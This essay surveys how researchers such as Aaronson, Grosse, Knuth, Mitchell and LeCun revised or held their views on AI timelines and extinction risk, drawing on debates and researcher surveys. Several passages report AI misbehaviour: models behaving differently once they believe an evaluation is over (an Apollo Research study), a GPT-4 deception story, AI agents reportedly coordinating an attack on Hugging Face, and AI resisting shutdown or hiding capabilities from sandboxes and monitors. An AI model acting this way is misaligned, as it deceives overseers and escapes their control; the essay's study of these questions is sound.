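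Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for more than 20 years that AI could kill everyone, objected in a comment on the post. He thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. The two argued again in a 2009 podcast, where Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that AI could plausibly be thousands of years away.

Uncertainty in the exponent should have made him take short timelines more seriously. Suppose the wait is 10^*x* years, and *x* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Then the wait has a 50% chance of being longer than a century, but also a 25% chance of being shorter than ten years. The 25% figure depends on where the range starts. Someone who rules out waits under ten years gets zero, but a person this uncertain needs a reason to rule them out.

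In December 2023, Aaronson came to much the same conclusion in *On being wrong about AI*. He had thought he was being radically uncertain, but he had demanded proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same. Yudkowsky had told him something similar 15 years earlier.

Aaronson also had a doubt that did not depend on when superintelligent AI might arrive. Even if it might one day kill everyone, he used to ask, what did people want him to do about it now? In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022, he explained that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because otherwise researchers cannot tell when they have gone wrong. Quantum computing had theorems long before it had large machines. AI safety had seemed to him to have neither theorems nor experiments, and he had feared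 that its followers would work on whatever their leaders considered important.

GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, removed much of this doubt. Aaronson said researchers could test safety measures on them, even though they were not dangerous in themselves. In June 2022, he announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave, later extended to two, to work on safety at the company. ChatGPT came out five months after the announcement, so it cannot have been the cause. He says he changed his mind about the pace of AI sometime during the pandemic.

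Readers of Scott Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take for him to work on AI safety. He answered that he would need a technical question that looked answerable and that he could approach from an unusual angle. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious. Aaronson accepted OpenAI's offer before he had settled on such a question. Either he had meant the condition loosely, or the people he talked to had persuaded him that he would find one.

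Aaronson considered how a weaker mind can check the work of a stronger one. Some of the safety researchers he met wanted to discuss a theorem called IP = PSPACE. Roughly, it shows that a checker with limited computing power can verify the answers of a far more powerful but untrustworthy machine by asking it a series of partly random questions. This works for any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. People supervising a superhuman AI would be in the checker's position. But the theorem covers only problems with an exact mathematical statement, and nobody has one for "this plan is safe". Aaronson was less excited about the idea than those researchers were.

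Aaronson found it ironic that, as AI systems improved, Yudkowsky became convinced that humanity was almost certainly doomed, while Aaronson himself became more hopeful about safety research because researchers finally had something to test. Hinton and Bengio became more frightened by the same progress.

Some critics said Aaronson had waited until AI safety was respectable, and he agreed. He argued that research programs rarely succeed for decades while mainstream science opposes them, so the best time to join a fringe subject is when one can see how it might become mainstream. He acknowledged that this reasoning might be self-serving. Most scientists could comfortably follow the same policy, but if they all did, nobody would start the early work that later makes a subject respectable. Aaronson benefited from people who had not waited, including his former student Paul Christiano, who had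 already brought ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

### Grosse and the regular gains from scale

In June 2023 Grosse told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career, progress had been so slow that it "hardly even made sense to talk about human-level AI". He now thought people could no longer dismiss the risks out of hand, and that those who did needed to give a more precise argument for why the systems were safe.

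He gave the regular gains from scale as a reason. Researchers who train a series of language models of increasing size usually find that the error falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law. A common form is

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the average error in predicting the next word, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *L*₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. The researchers fit the other two numbers, *a* and *b*, to their results. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the removable part of the error by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%.

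Each step is small, but researchers can predict it before anyone pays for it, so a skeptic has to explain where and why the trend will stop. Grosse thought the remaining weaknesses of language models were a matter of degree, and that even their reasoning, long considered the weak point of neural networks, was approaching human level. He also doubted that the brain does anything a silicon chip could not simulate.

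However, a scaling law predicts a model's error in guessing words, and nobody knows exactly which abilities a given level of error will bring. Aaronson makes this point in defence of his old skepticism, and he also warned in his lecture that developers were running out of text to train on. But he had seen enough improvement to distrust arguments from individual failures. GPT-3 confidently answered that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race, but he found that newer models often got right the common-sense questions that older ones had got wrong, so a skeptic's examples might soon be out of date.

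Grosse's earlier doubt is harder to date than Aaronson's, because the evidence for it is his recollection in 2023. He was probably worried well before then. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* page, he writes that machines smarter than people seem likely within a few decades, and that the only hope for a good outcome is to prepare well in advance. The statement is undated, but the web address of the photograph beside it indicates that the institute uploaded the picture in September 2021. If the text is equally old, Grosse was worried before Google described PaLM and more than a year before ChatGPT. On the same page, he listed scaling laws among his research plans and called them important for forecasting AI, which fits the reason he gave in 2023.

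Grosse probably already shared some of Hinton's concern when Hinton emailed him. Hinton credits their conversation with encouraging him to leave Google and speak out, so if anything, Grosse seems to have influenced Hinton.

Grosse has since made safety his main subject. He writes on his university page that making AI systems reliably share human values seems like the most important thing to work on now. He is still a professor at Toronto and also works on Anthropic's alignment team. There he studies training data attribution, which means finding out which training examples caused a model to behave in a particular way.

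Suppose a model unexpectedly asks a user not to switch it off. It may have picked this up from science fiction, or it may have learned in training that staying switched on helps it finish tasks. The direct way to find out would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the request becomes less likely, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of examples. A standard shortcut, called an influence function, estimates the effect of giving example *z* slightly more weight in training:

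influence of *z* ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*).

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the model's error on *z* changes as each connection changes, and ∇*f* does the same for the behaviour in question. *H* describes how the connections jointly affect the overall training error. For a model with a billion connections, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They can use the result to find the examples worth reading, but they still have to work out why those examples mattered.

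Grosse also wants to know how to remove dangerous information from a trained model, and how to make a system safe when it is capable of strategic deception. Like Aaronson, he has looked at how to check a stronger mind. His group has trained pairs of networks in which one has to give answers that the other can easily check.

### Knuth's twenty questions and the cycles

In April 2023, Knuth tested ChatGPT with 20 questions that he had thought up on his bicycle ride home and asked a graduate student to type in (Knuth, 2023). He did not need the answers and mainly wanted to see what form they would take.

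Knuth found many of ChatGPT's answers extremely impressive and thought the prose was better than 99% of what people write, but he was less happy with the facts. One answer listed 51 chapters and an epilogue for Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*, with a title for each part. Knuth counted 77 chapters and no epilogue, and the part titles were wrong. Another answer had the sun directly overhead in Kagoshima on 4 July, although the city is too far north for that ever to happen. When he asked for a sentence made up entirely of five-letter words, five of the eight words in the reply had five letters, which he thought was better than most people could do. He was struck by how believable the confident tone made the invented answers.

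Nearly three years later, Knuth (2026) opened *Claude's Cycles* with the words "Shock! Shock!" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

The problem concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points. Each point has three coordinates, which run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way arrows lead out of every point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate, with *m* − 1 wrapping round to 0. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the arrows that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Knuth wanted a rule that would divide all the arrows into three such cycles for every *m* greater than 2. When *m* is 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each cycle uses 27 arrows.

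Knuth had solved the case *m* = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16 by computer, but no general rule. Stappers then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's words. Claude's early attempts with simple formulas and brute-force search failed. The fifteenth sorted the points into layers by *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every arrow adds 1 to the sum, so every arrow leads to the next layer. Much later, Claude went back to a solution from one of its own searches and found that in each layer, the right choice of arrow depended on only one coordinate. After about an hour, and 31 attempts, it had a rule for odd *m*. For the first cycle, the rule is:

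- If *s* = 0, increase *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise increase *k*.
- If *s* is between 0 and *m* − 1, increase *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise increase *j*.
- If *s* = *m* − 1, increase *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise increase *j*.

For *m* = 3, one route starts at 022, goes through 002, 000, 001 and 011, and reaches all 27 points before it returns to 022.

Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and remind it repeatedly to record its progress. He tested the rule for all 50 odd values from 3 to 101, and Knuth himself wrote the proof that it always works. Claude then got stuck on even values of *m*, and eventually could not write and run its test programs properly. Soon afterwards, other people used one OpenAI model to find a rule for even values from 8 upwards and another to write a 14-page proof, which Knuth called apparently flawless. The man who asked for the proof said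 he did not have to edit it.

Claude's solution was better evidence of ability than the 2023 conversation with ChatGPT. Anyone can run Claude's program and check every arrow, whereas a reader needed a copy of *The Haj* to discover that ChatGPT had invented its contents. The problem also had no published solution, so Claude could not have copied the answer from its training data. But it is only one problem, and of a kind where a computer can quickly test thousands of guesses. Knuth drew no wider conclusion about human-level AI.

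### What they did not concede

Knuth is delighted in his note and says nothing about danger. He had come closest to a warning in 2023, when he praised a column by Marcus on the "terrifying consequences" of chatbots. He did not list the consequences, but he had just complained about convincing falsehoods. He said then that he would leave such research to others, and in 2026 he asked readers not to write to him about the subject because he had to get back to his book.

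Grosse conceded that people have to take the risks seriously, but in the New Statesman he did not say that catastrophe was likely. The "good chance" of humanity's end in Hinton's email was Hinton's estimate, which Grosse was only reporting. His later language is stronger. According to the description of his 2024 research project in Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, AI systems "will learn potentially catastrophic capabilities". This predicts what the systems will be able to do but leaves open whether developers can control them.

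Aaronson doesn't accept that he should have predicted the progress, and wrote in December 2023 that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have predicted it. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, agreed in a comment under the post that the theory of the time had suggested such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. This is a fair defence of Aaronson's failure to predict the boom, but a weaker defence of his suggestion that the wait might be thousands of years.

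Aaronson's view of the danger changed even less. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, he estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing the research with extreme caution.

Part of Aaronson's explanation was openly emotional. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and he did not want to fear a machine merely because it was cleverer than he was. He had expressed a similar feeling in 2008, when he wrote that if witty and original machines made humans obsolete, he would salute them.

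Many people who expect AI to kill everyone rely on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. Aaronson agreed that such a machine was possible but thought it would be hard to produce. He argued that education has generally improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that the Allies won the Second World War partly because their better cause attracted better scientists.

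A commenter replied that German universities had been among the best in the world before the Nazis took over. A more basic problem is that education may improve people's goals by building on the capacity for sympathy they are born with, in which case it would do nothing for a machine that had none. Aaronson acknowledged that Yudkowsky could list at least 30 differences between the human and machine cases.

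The 2% is also a rough figure, which Aaronson later joked was the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that everyone else would. He said it applied only to the classic scenario of a superintelligent machine pursuing a goal of its own. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI was one cause among several, such as a nuclear war. His figure therefore covers less than Hinton's later 10% to 20%, and the two men may disagree less than the numbers suggest.

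## Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun: the same results without the same change

Aaronson, Grosse and Knuth each revised their views as language models improved. Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun changed theirs very little, though they were close to the people who changed their minds most. Mitchell wrote her thesis under Hofstadter and was present at Google in 2014 when he told the engineers he was terrified. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and told The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, that he worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s. Both knew how the systems worked and saw the same results as their friends.

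But Mitchell and LeCun disagree with each other. Mitchell is mainly skeptical about timelines and thinks machines will stay well below human level for a long time. LeCun expects superhuman AI and mainly doubts that it will be dangerous.

### Mitchell's hundred years

Mitchell went to the 2014 meeting believing that AI had improved a lot in a few narrow areas but had nothing like the general intelligence of a person. She writes in her book that she didn't expect it to get there within a century. She thought that people who expected it much sooner, including several of the engineers, vastly underestimated how complex human intelligence is. But the meeting unsettled her too, and she left wondering whether she had underestimated the AI of the day.

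She later told an interviewer that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on the exponential growth of computer hardware, but that knowledge of how intelligence works was not growing exponentially. She also recalled an American military research program that had tried to recreate a cat's intelligence with neural networks and failed completely. The 2008 project that best fits her description had a budget of about $5 million. If that is the one she meant, its failure was weak evidence about what a much better-funded project could do. Language models also weakened her argument about knowledge to some extent, because their developers made them more capable without first working out how intelligence works.

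In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell and a colleague submitted *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023), a survey of the arguments for and against the claim that these models understand language in any humanlike sense. Mitchell dislikes being called an AI skeptic. She says that she works in AI and thinks human-level intelligence will be harder to achieve than others think.

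### Three ways a test score can mislead

Mitchell (2023) replied to Hinton and Bengio in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, which *Science* published on 13 July 2023, the day Brooks's column about Hofstadter appeared. Mitchell quotes both men and argues that their extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. She gives three reasons to be more careful about GPT-4's high exam marks than about the same marks from a student.

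One problem is contamination, meaning that a model trained on much of the web may have already seen the exam questions. OpenAI tried to rule this out by searching the training data for exact matches, but that misses questions that were slightly reworded. Critics also noticed that on one set of programming problems, GPT-4 did much better on those published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. Memorization can inflate a score substantially. For example, a model that has memorized the answers to a third of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest scores 60%.

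Another is robustness. Teachers assume that a student who answers one question correctly could answer a very similar one. A professor at the Wharton business school had given ChatGPT an A+ on a question from his final exam. Mitchell wrote a question that tested the same concept in different words, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. Microsoft researchers had cited GPT-4's answer to a puzzle about physical objects as evidence that it had a form of general intelligence, but GPT-4 failed badly on Mitchell's version. Her tests were single trials, so these failures could be accidents of wording, just as the earlier successes could.

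Mitchell's remaining worry is that the tests are badly made. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can contain clues that give away the answer. One system learned to recognise malignant skin tumours partly by detecting rulers, which seldom appeared in photographs of harmless ones. Another reached human level on a reasoning benchmark because certain words, such as "not", were more common in the right answers. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and in half of the questions exactly one answer contains "not" and is right 80% of the time. A program that always picks that answer, and guesses on the other questions, will score 65% without understanding anything.

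Mitchell's best example is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. A researcher tested GPT-4 on 40 tasks of a kind psychologists use with children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-4 correctly answered that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, and it solved nearly all the other tasks. A second group then varied the tasks systematically and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models seemed to rely on "shallow heuristics".

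In 2026, Wright still cited the original result as evidence that language models can model other minds, and did not mention the second study. He also made up a scenario in which a student admires a classmate's girlfriend and a teacher humiliates that classmate. ChatGPT said the student might feel schadenfreude, and this convinced Wright. Mitchell would want to see how ChatGPT did on many versions of the story.

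Mitchell takes her remedy from the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who compares AI systems to young children, another kind of mind that researchers can't simply question. He suggests giving several versions of each question and systematically varying the concept behind it. Mitchell adds that companies should be open about how they train their models. If a system passed such tests on questions it could not have seen, that would answer her objections in *Science*, so this is the closest she comes in that piece to saying what would change her mind. The tests measure ability, though, so passing them would not show that a system was dangerous.

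### How her argument has aged

Bengio's new range, taken at face value, implied a likelihood ratio in the hundreds for what he saw that winter. Mitchell, in effect, put the ratio for exam scores close to 1, because a model that had memorised the questions would score well even if human-level AI was a century off. Anyone who accepts this should keep their previous estimate, which in Mitchell's case was more than a century. She therefore had a good reason not to revise her estimate in response to the exam scores, but that reason doesn't show that the estimate was right.

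Some later results are harder to explain away. Claude's rule for Knuth's cycles was new and has to work for every arrow, so neither memory nor a lucky clue in the question can account for it. Contamination may still inflate any particular benchmark score, but it can no longer explain everything impressive these systems do.

Mitchell's point about robustness has held up better. Claude had trouble keeping records and running its own test programs while it worked on Knuth's problem. That would be very odd in a mathematician, but it fits Mitchell's remark, in the National Academies' *Just How Intelligent Is Artificial Intelligence?*, that the systems are a "weird mix of being very smart and very dumb". The models' failures on her questions in 2023 are little evidence about the models of 2026, but her advice to test several versions of a question is as useful as it was then.

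She also disputes one of the results that moved Bengio. *Communications of the ACM* quotes her as saying that language models have not passed the Turing test, and that Turing proposed it as a way of thinking about machine intelligence rather than a well-defined exam. In *Science*, she notes that a chatbot passed a staged version in 2014, and counts it among programs with little intelligence. If a program that weak can pass one version, it isn't much of a milestone when a better program passes an informal one.

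In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell said that AI systems have no agency and don't want anything. She complained about a newspaper report that GPT-4 had hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied to him about being a program. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 had no access to the web, and that a person had suggested using TaskRabbit and typed everything in. Wright still tells the story as though the model had chosen on its own to deceive someone.

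Mitchell was right to correct the story, but it is now much harder to say that a person is behind every step. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face among themselves. They broke in whether or not they wanted anything, which philosophers can still debate.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

In 2023, LeCun thought the main thing AI systems lacked was an understanding of how the world works, which he said babies and animals have, according to the New Statesman. Mitchell made a similar argument to The Hub. People have bodies, she said, and from infancy they act on the world to see what happens. They learn a great deal that nobody writes down, such as what a toddler finds out about balance by knocking over towers of blocks, so a model trained on text never learns it.

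Hinton didn't accept that a system has to act on something to understand it. He told the New Statesman that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. This counts against the most extreme version of LeCun's claim, but astrophysicists may understand black holes partly through what they learned from falling blocks as toddlers. Hinton agreed that handling objects changes how well one understands them. He expected future models to learn from images as well as text, and thought developers could attach them to robots. LeCun has described that as "easier said than done".

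Someone can think AI is missing an ingredient and still expect it to be found soon. Bengio told The Hub that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in just a few years, and Tegmark said LeCun had shortened his timelines a bit. Both were about to debate LeCun, so they are not ideal sources. But LeCun was working on the missing parts himself, and he didn't tell The Hub that they would take many decades.

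LeCun also said ChatGPT had not shaken him because researchers had already been surprised two or three years earlier. The public was surprised later, he said, because it noticed products rather than papers. He had known about the main ideas, such as the transformer and training on the next word, for some time. That is a good reason not to change his mind, since he would learn nothing new from a result he already expected. His explanation would be more convincing if it came with a prediction made beforehand. He also admitted that very large models had some properties that were "somewhat unexpected".

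In June 2023, LeCun bet that autoregressive language models, the word-by-word kind behind ChatGPT, would disappear within five years. He expected them to be replaced by systems that were easier to control and could perhaps reason and plan. By October 2026, the leading companies were still building on autoregressive models and had made them much better at reasoning. LeCun has until June 2028 and could still win the bet, but it looks worse than when he made it. He still holds that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

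### Why he thinks takeover is easy to prevent

In a tweet on 2 April 2023, LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". This claim is separate from the one about what language models lack, and he defended it to The Hub with different arguments.

LeCun compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had invented one, yet people now fly without worrying. He thinks human-level AI will develop the same way. Engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and make them smarter step by step, with the ability to switch them off at each stage. He said the idea that a machine could become superintelligent the moment someone turns it on is science fiction.

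This plan works only if a system behaves the same way inside the sandbox as outside it. Hinton told the New Statesman that machines with any sense would hide how much smarter they were, and that people would be too dependent on them to turn them off. Wright describes some early evidence for the first worry. In 2024 Apollo Research let several models, including one of Meta's, discover that they were being evaluated and that their evaluators' aims conflicted with their basic instructions. The models followed the evaluators' aims more often during the evaluation than after they believed it was over. The values they went back to were harmless, and Apollo had set up the conflict deliberately. Still, an engineer who had watched only the test would have been wrong about how the models would behave afterward.

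LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He says chimpanzees and baboons have that desire because they evolved in hierarchical groups, while orangutans don't have it. He adds that the smartest people usually aren't the ones who want to lead. Bengio's reply, like Hinton's argument about subgoals, doesn't require a desire to dominate. Bengio told The Hub that a system with almost any goal has a reason to survive and to control its surroundings.

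LeCun would prevent this by writing safe objectives into the machine. Bengio told the New Statesman that such objectives are very hard to get right, for the same reason he distrusts lists of safety rules.

If nobody could make advanced AI safe, LeCun said, people would not build it. He pointed out that engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then gave them up as too dangerous. But governments kept building nuclear weapons in the same decade, because a country without them feared a rival that had them. Tegmark expects AI to follow the pattern of nuclear weapons. He told The Hub that companies and armies that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose to rivals that hand them over.

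At the end of the interview, LeCun said that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if somebody reached human-level intelligence just by making them bigger. He wasn't worried, because he didn't think that would work and he had a safer design in mind. He admitted that nobody had built his design yet and that he didn't know whether it would work.

So LeCun's two claims are less independent than they seem. He could accept that superhuman AI will arrive next year and stay calm, provided it is the kind he favors. If it is a scaled-up language model, he has reason to be afraid, given how he describes such models. The Hugging Face attack fits his low opinion of language models' safety, but fits less well with his confidence that people won't build dangerous machines or that a sandbox will contain them.

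LeCun never offered this as a condition for changing his mind. When the interviewer, Rudyard Griffiths, asked what he would need to see to become concerned, LeCun talked about Hinton's "epiphany" and repeated that intelligence doesn't lead to dominance, without naming any result.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto. Tegmark, an MIT professor, had helped lead the campaign for a pause. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The motion gave no date, which was awkward for Mitchell because she had told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years.

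Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, compares the four positions in a table. He supported the motion and warns readers that he is heavily biased. By his account, LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but said people would keep it under control, while Mitchell said it was not possible that soon. If LeCun was right that it was possible, Mitchell lost her main reason for reassurance, but she had also told The Hub that the layers of institutions and technology in a modern society protect it from sudden shocks, including people using AI to do harm.

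Mitchell also argued on stage that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people meant, so it would not destroy them by misreading an instruction. A commenter on von Wendt's post thought her opponents had missed the obvious answer, that such a machine might understand and not care. Mitchell's other main argument was that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, which could be true even if the motion was also true.

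The debaters disagreed widely about the size of the risk. LeCun said it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt gives Tegmark's own estimate as more than 10%. Mitchell declined to give a number. Von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10% to 50%, until Bengio wrote in to correct him. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not of a catastrophe, and Bengio had got it from a show of hands at a research workshop.

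Von Wendt came away with a better opinion of LeCun, but wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came with his job at Meta. LeCun has since left the company, and Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He didn't become more worried about AI when he left, which is slight evidence that his optimism didn't depend on the job. But he has bet publicly against language models and now runs a rival effort, so he still has an interest in being right about them.

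Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first reported 61% in favour, then corrected this to 64%. On the corrected figures, LeCun and Mitchell won by moving the vote three points their way, although most voters still disagreed with them.

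A three-point shift could easily be noise. If 1,000 people had voted each time, and each group were a separate random sample of the same public, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The people who answered the email may also have differed from those who voted in the hall. Nor does the vote support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, because the totals would have moved by the same three points if 20% had switched to one side and 17% to the other.

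One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points of the evening, but still moved towards Bengio's position. He already knew and agreed with their arguments, so only Bengio had told him anything new.

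## How far other researchers and forecasters moved

Journalists quoted Hinton and Bengio because they had changed their minds, and LeCun and Mitchell were worth inviting to a debate because they had not, so their views don't show what the thousands of other people who publish AI research thought. The best record of those researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led its large survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

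### Dates first, danger later

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It collected answers between June and August 2022, after Google had described PaLM but before ChatGPT was released. The group asked almost the same questions in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the group sent 19,874 invitations to authors from six conferences and journals and received 2,052 answers. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

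| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence here means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column shows answers to AI Impacts' question about how likely future AI advances were to end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

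In 2016 the researchers' date for machine intelligence had been 2061, and it barely moved over the next six years, which included the transformer and GPT-3. It then moved 12 years earlier in little more than a year. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in the same period, so they were typical in direction and timing, but they went further than most. Hinton's estimate moved by at least 27 years, while the researchers' had moved by 17 even by the end of 2024. The researchers' new date of 2042 is within the range of 5 to 20 years that Bengio gave in 2023, but they saw only a 50% chance by then, while Bengio was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within his range.

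The median estimate of the danger stayed at 5% while the predicted dates were moving fastest, then doubled to 10% when they were moving more slowly. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across three versions of the question, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had chosen 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

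It is also unclear whether the answers should have risen in 2023, because the question has no deadline. Someone who thinks superhuman AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives should answer 5% whether she expects it in 2059 or 2047. She would give a higher number only if she thought, as Bengio did, that less time to prepare increases the danger.

The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the forecast was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 forecast is 56 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The researchers behind the survey do not know why the gap is so big. The same person could count as a timeline skeptic on one question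 and not on the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years for the takeover of every occupation.

There is little sign that ordinary researchers became campaigners. When researchers were asked in 2024 what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% wanted it faster and 34% wanted it slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited in Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher can estimate a 10% chance of extinction when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

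### New people or new opinions?

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its results cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. For example, a field might have 100 researchers, 30 of whom expect human-level AI before 2045. If ChatGPT attracts 40 newcomers who all expect it before then, the share rises from 30% to 50% (70 of 140) even though nobody has changed their mind. The average could also hide many changes of mind if they went in opposite directions.

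The sample also changed, from two conferences in the 2022 survey to six conferences and journals in later ones. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because their employers now publish less at those venues.

The surveys may overstate concern about AI because most of the researchers invited didn't respond. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% had responded in 2023, and suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI were less likely to open the survey. The response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 survey. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome would represent only about 34% of everyone invited. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in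 2023, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who responded with those of people who didn't. A constant bias would distort the level of concern but leave the trend roughly right, though the falling response rate makes it hard to be sure that the bias was constant.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

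### What an hour of argument did before ChatGPT

Finding out whether individuals change their minds requires going back to the same people, as Vael Gates did in 2022 with 97 AI researchers. Of these, 92 were chosen at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the method. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. They covered the alignment problem, which is how to make a system pursue what its designers intend, and a system's incentive to resist being switched off, which Russell had described.

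*Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% of the researchers, asked five or six months after their interviews with Gates, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so it can't explain the result. But PaLM and DALL-E 2 came out between the interviews and the follow-up and may have influenced the answers, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else.

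A "lasting effect" could also be small. Bengio might well have reported a lasting effect from Russell's book in 2019, since it made him more aware of the risk, but he went on working much as before. A researcher who remembered the arguments mainly for being weak could also have reported one. So arguments alone seem to have had some lasting effect on perhaps half of these researchers, but the 51% figure doesn't measure how many became concerned.

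### Forecasters who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded them for making accurate forecasts and for writing reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

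One question was about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster said 2.13%, and the median expert on the subject said 12%. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, so hindsight about its release could not have affected the forecasts.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Three of the questions were about standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International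 Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to what actually happened on these four questions, and the experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad question alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

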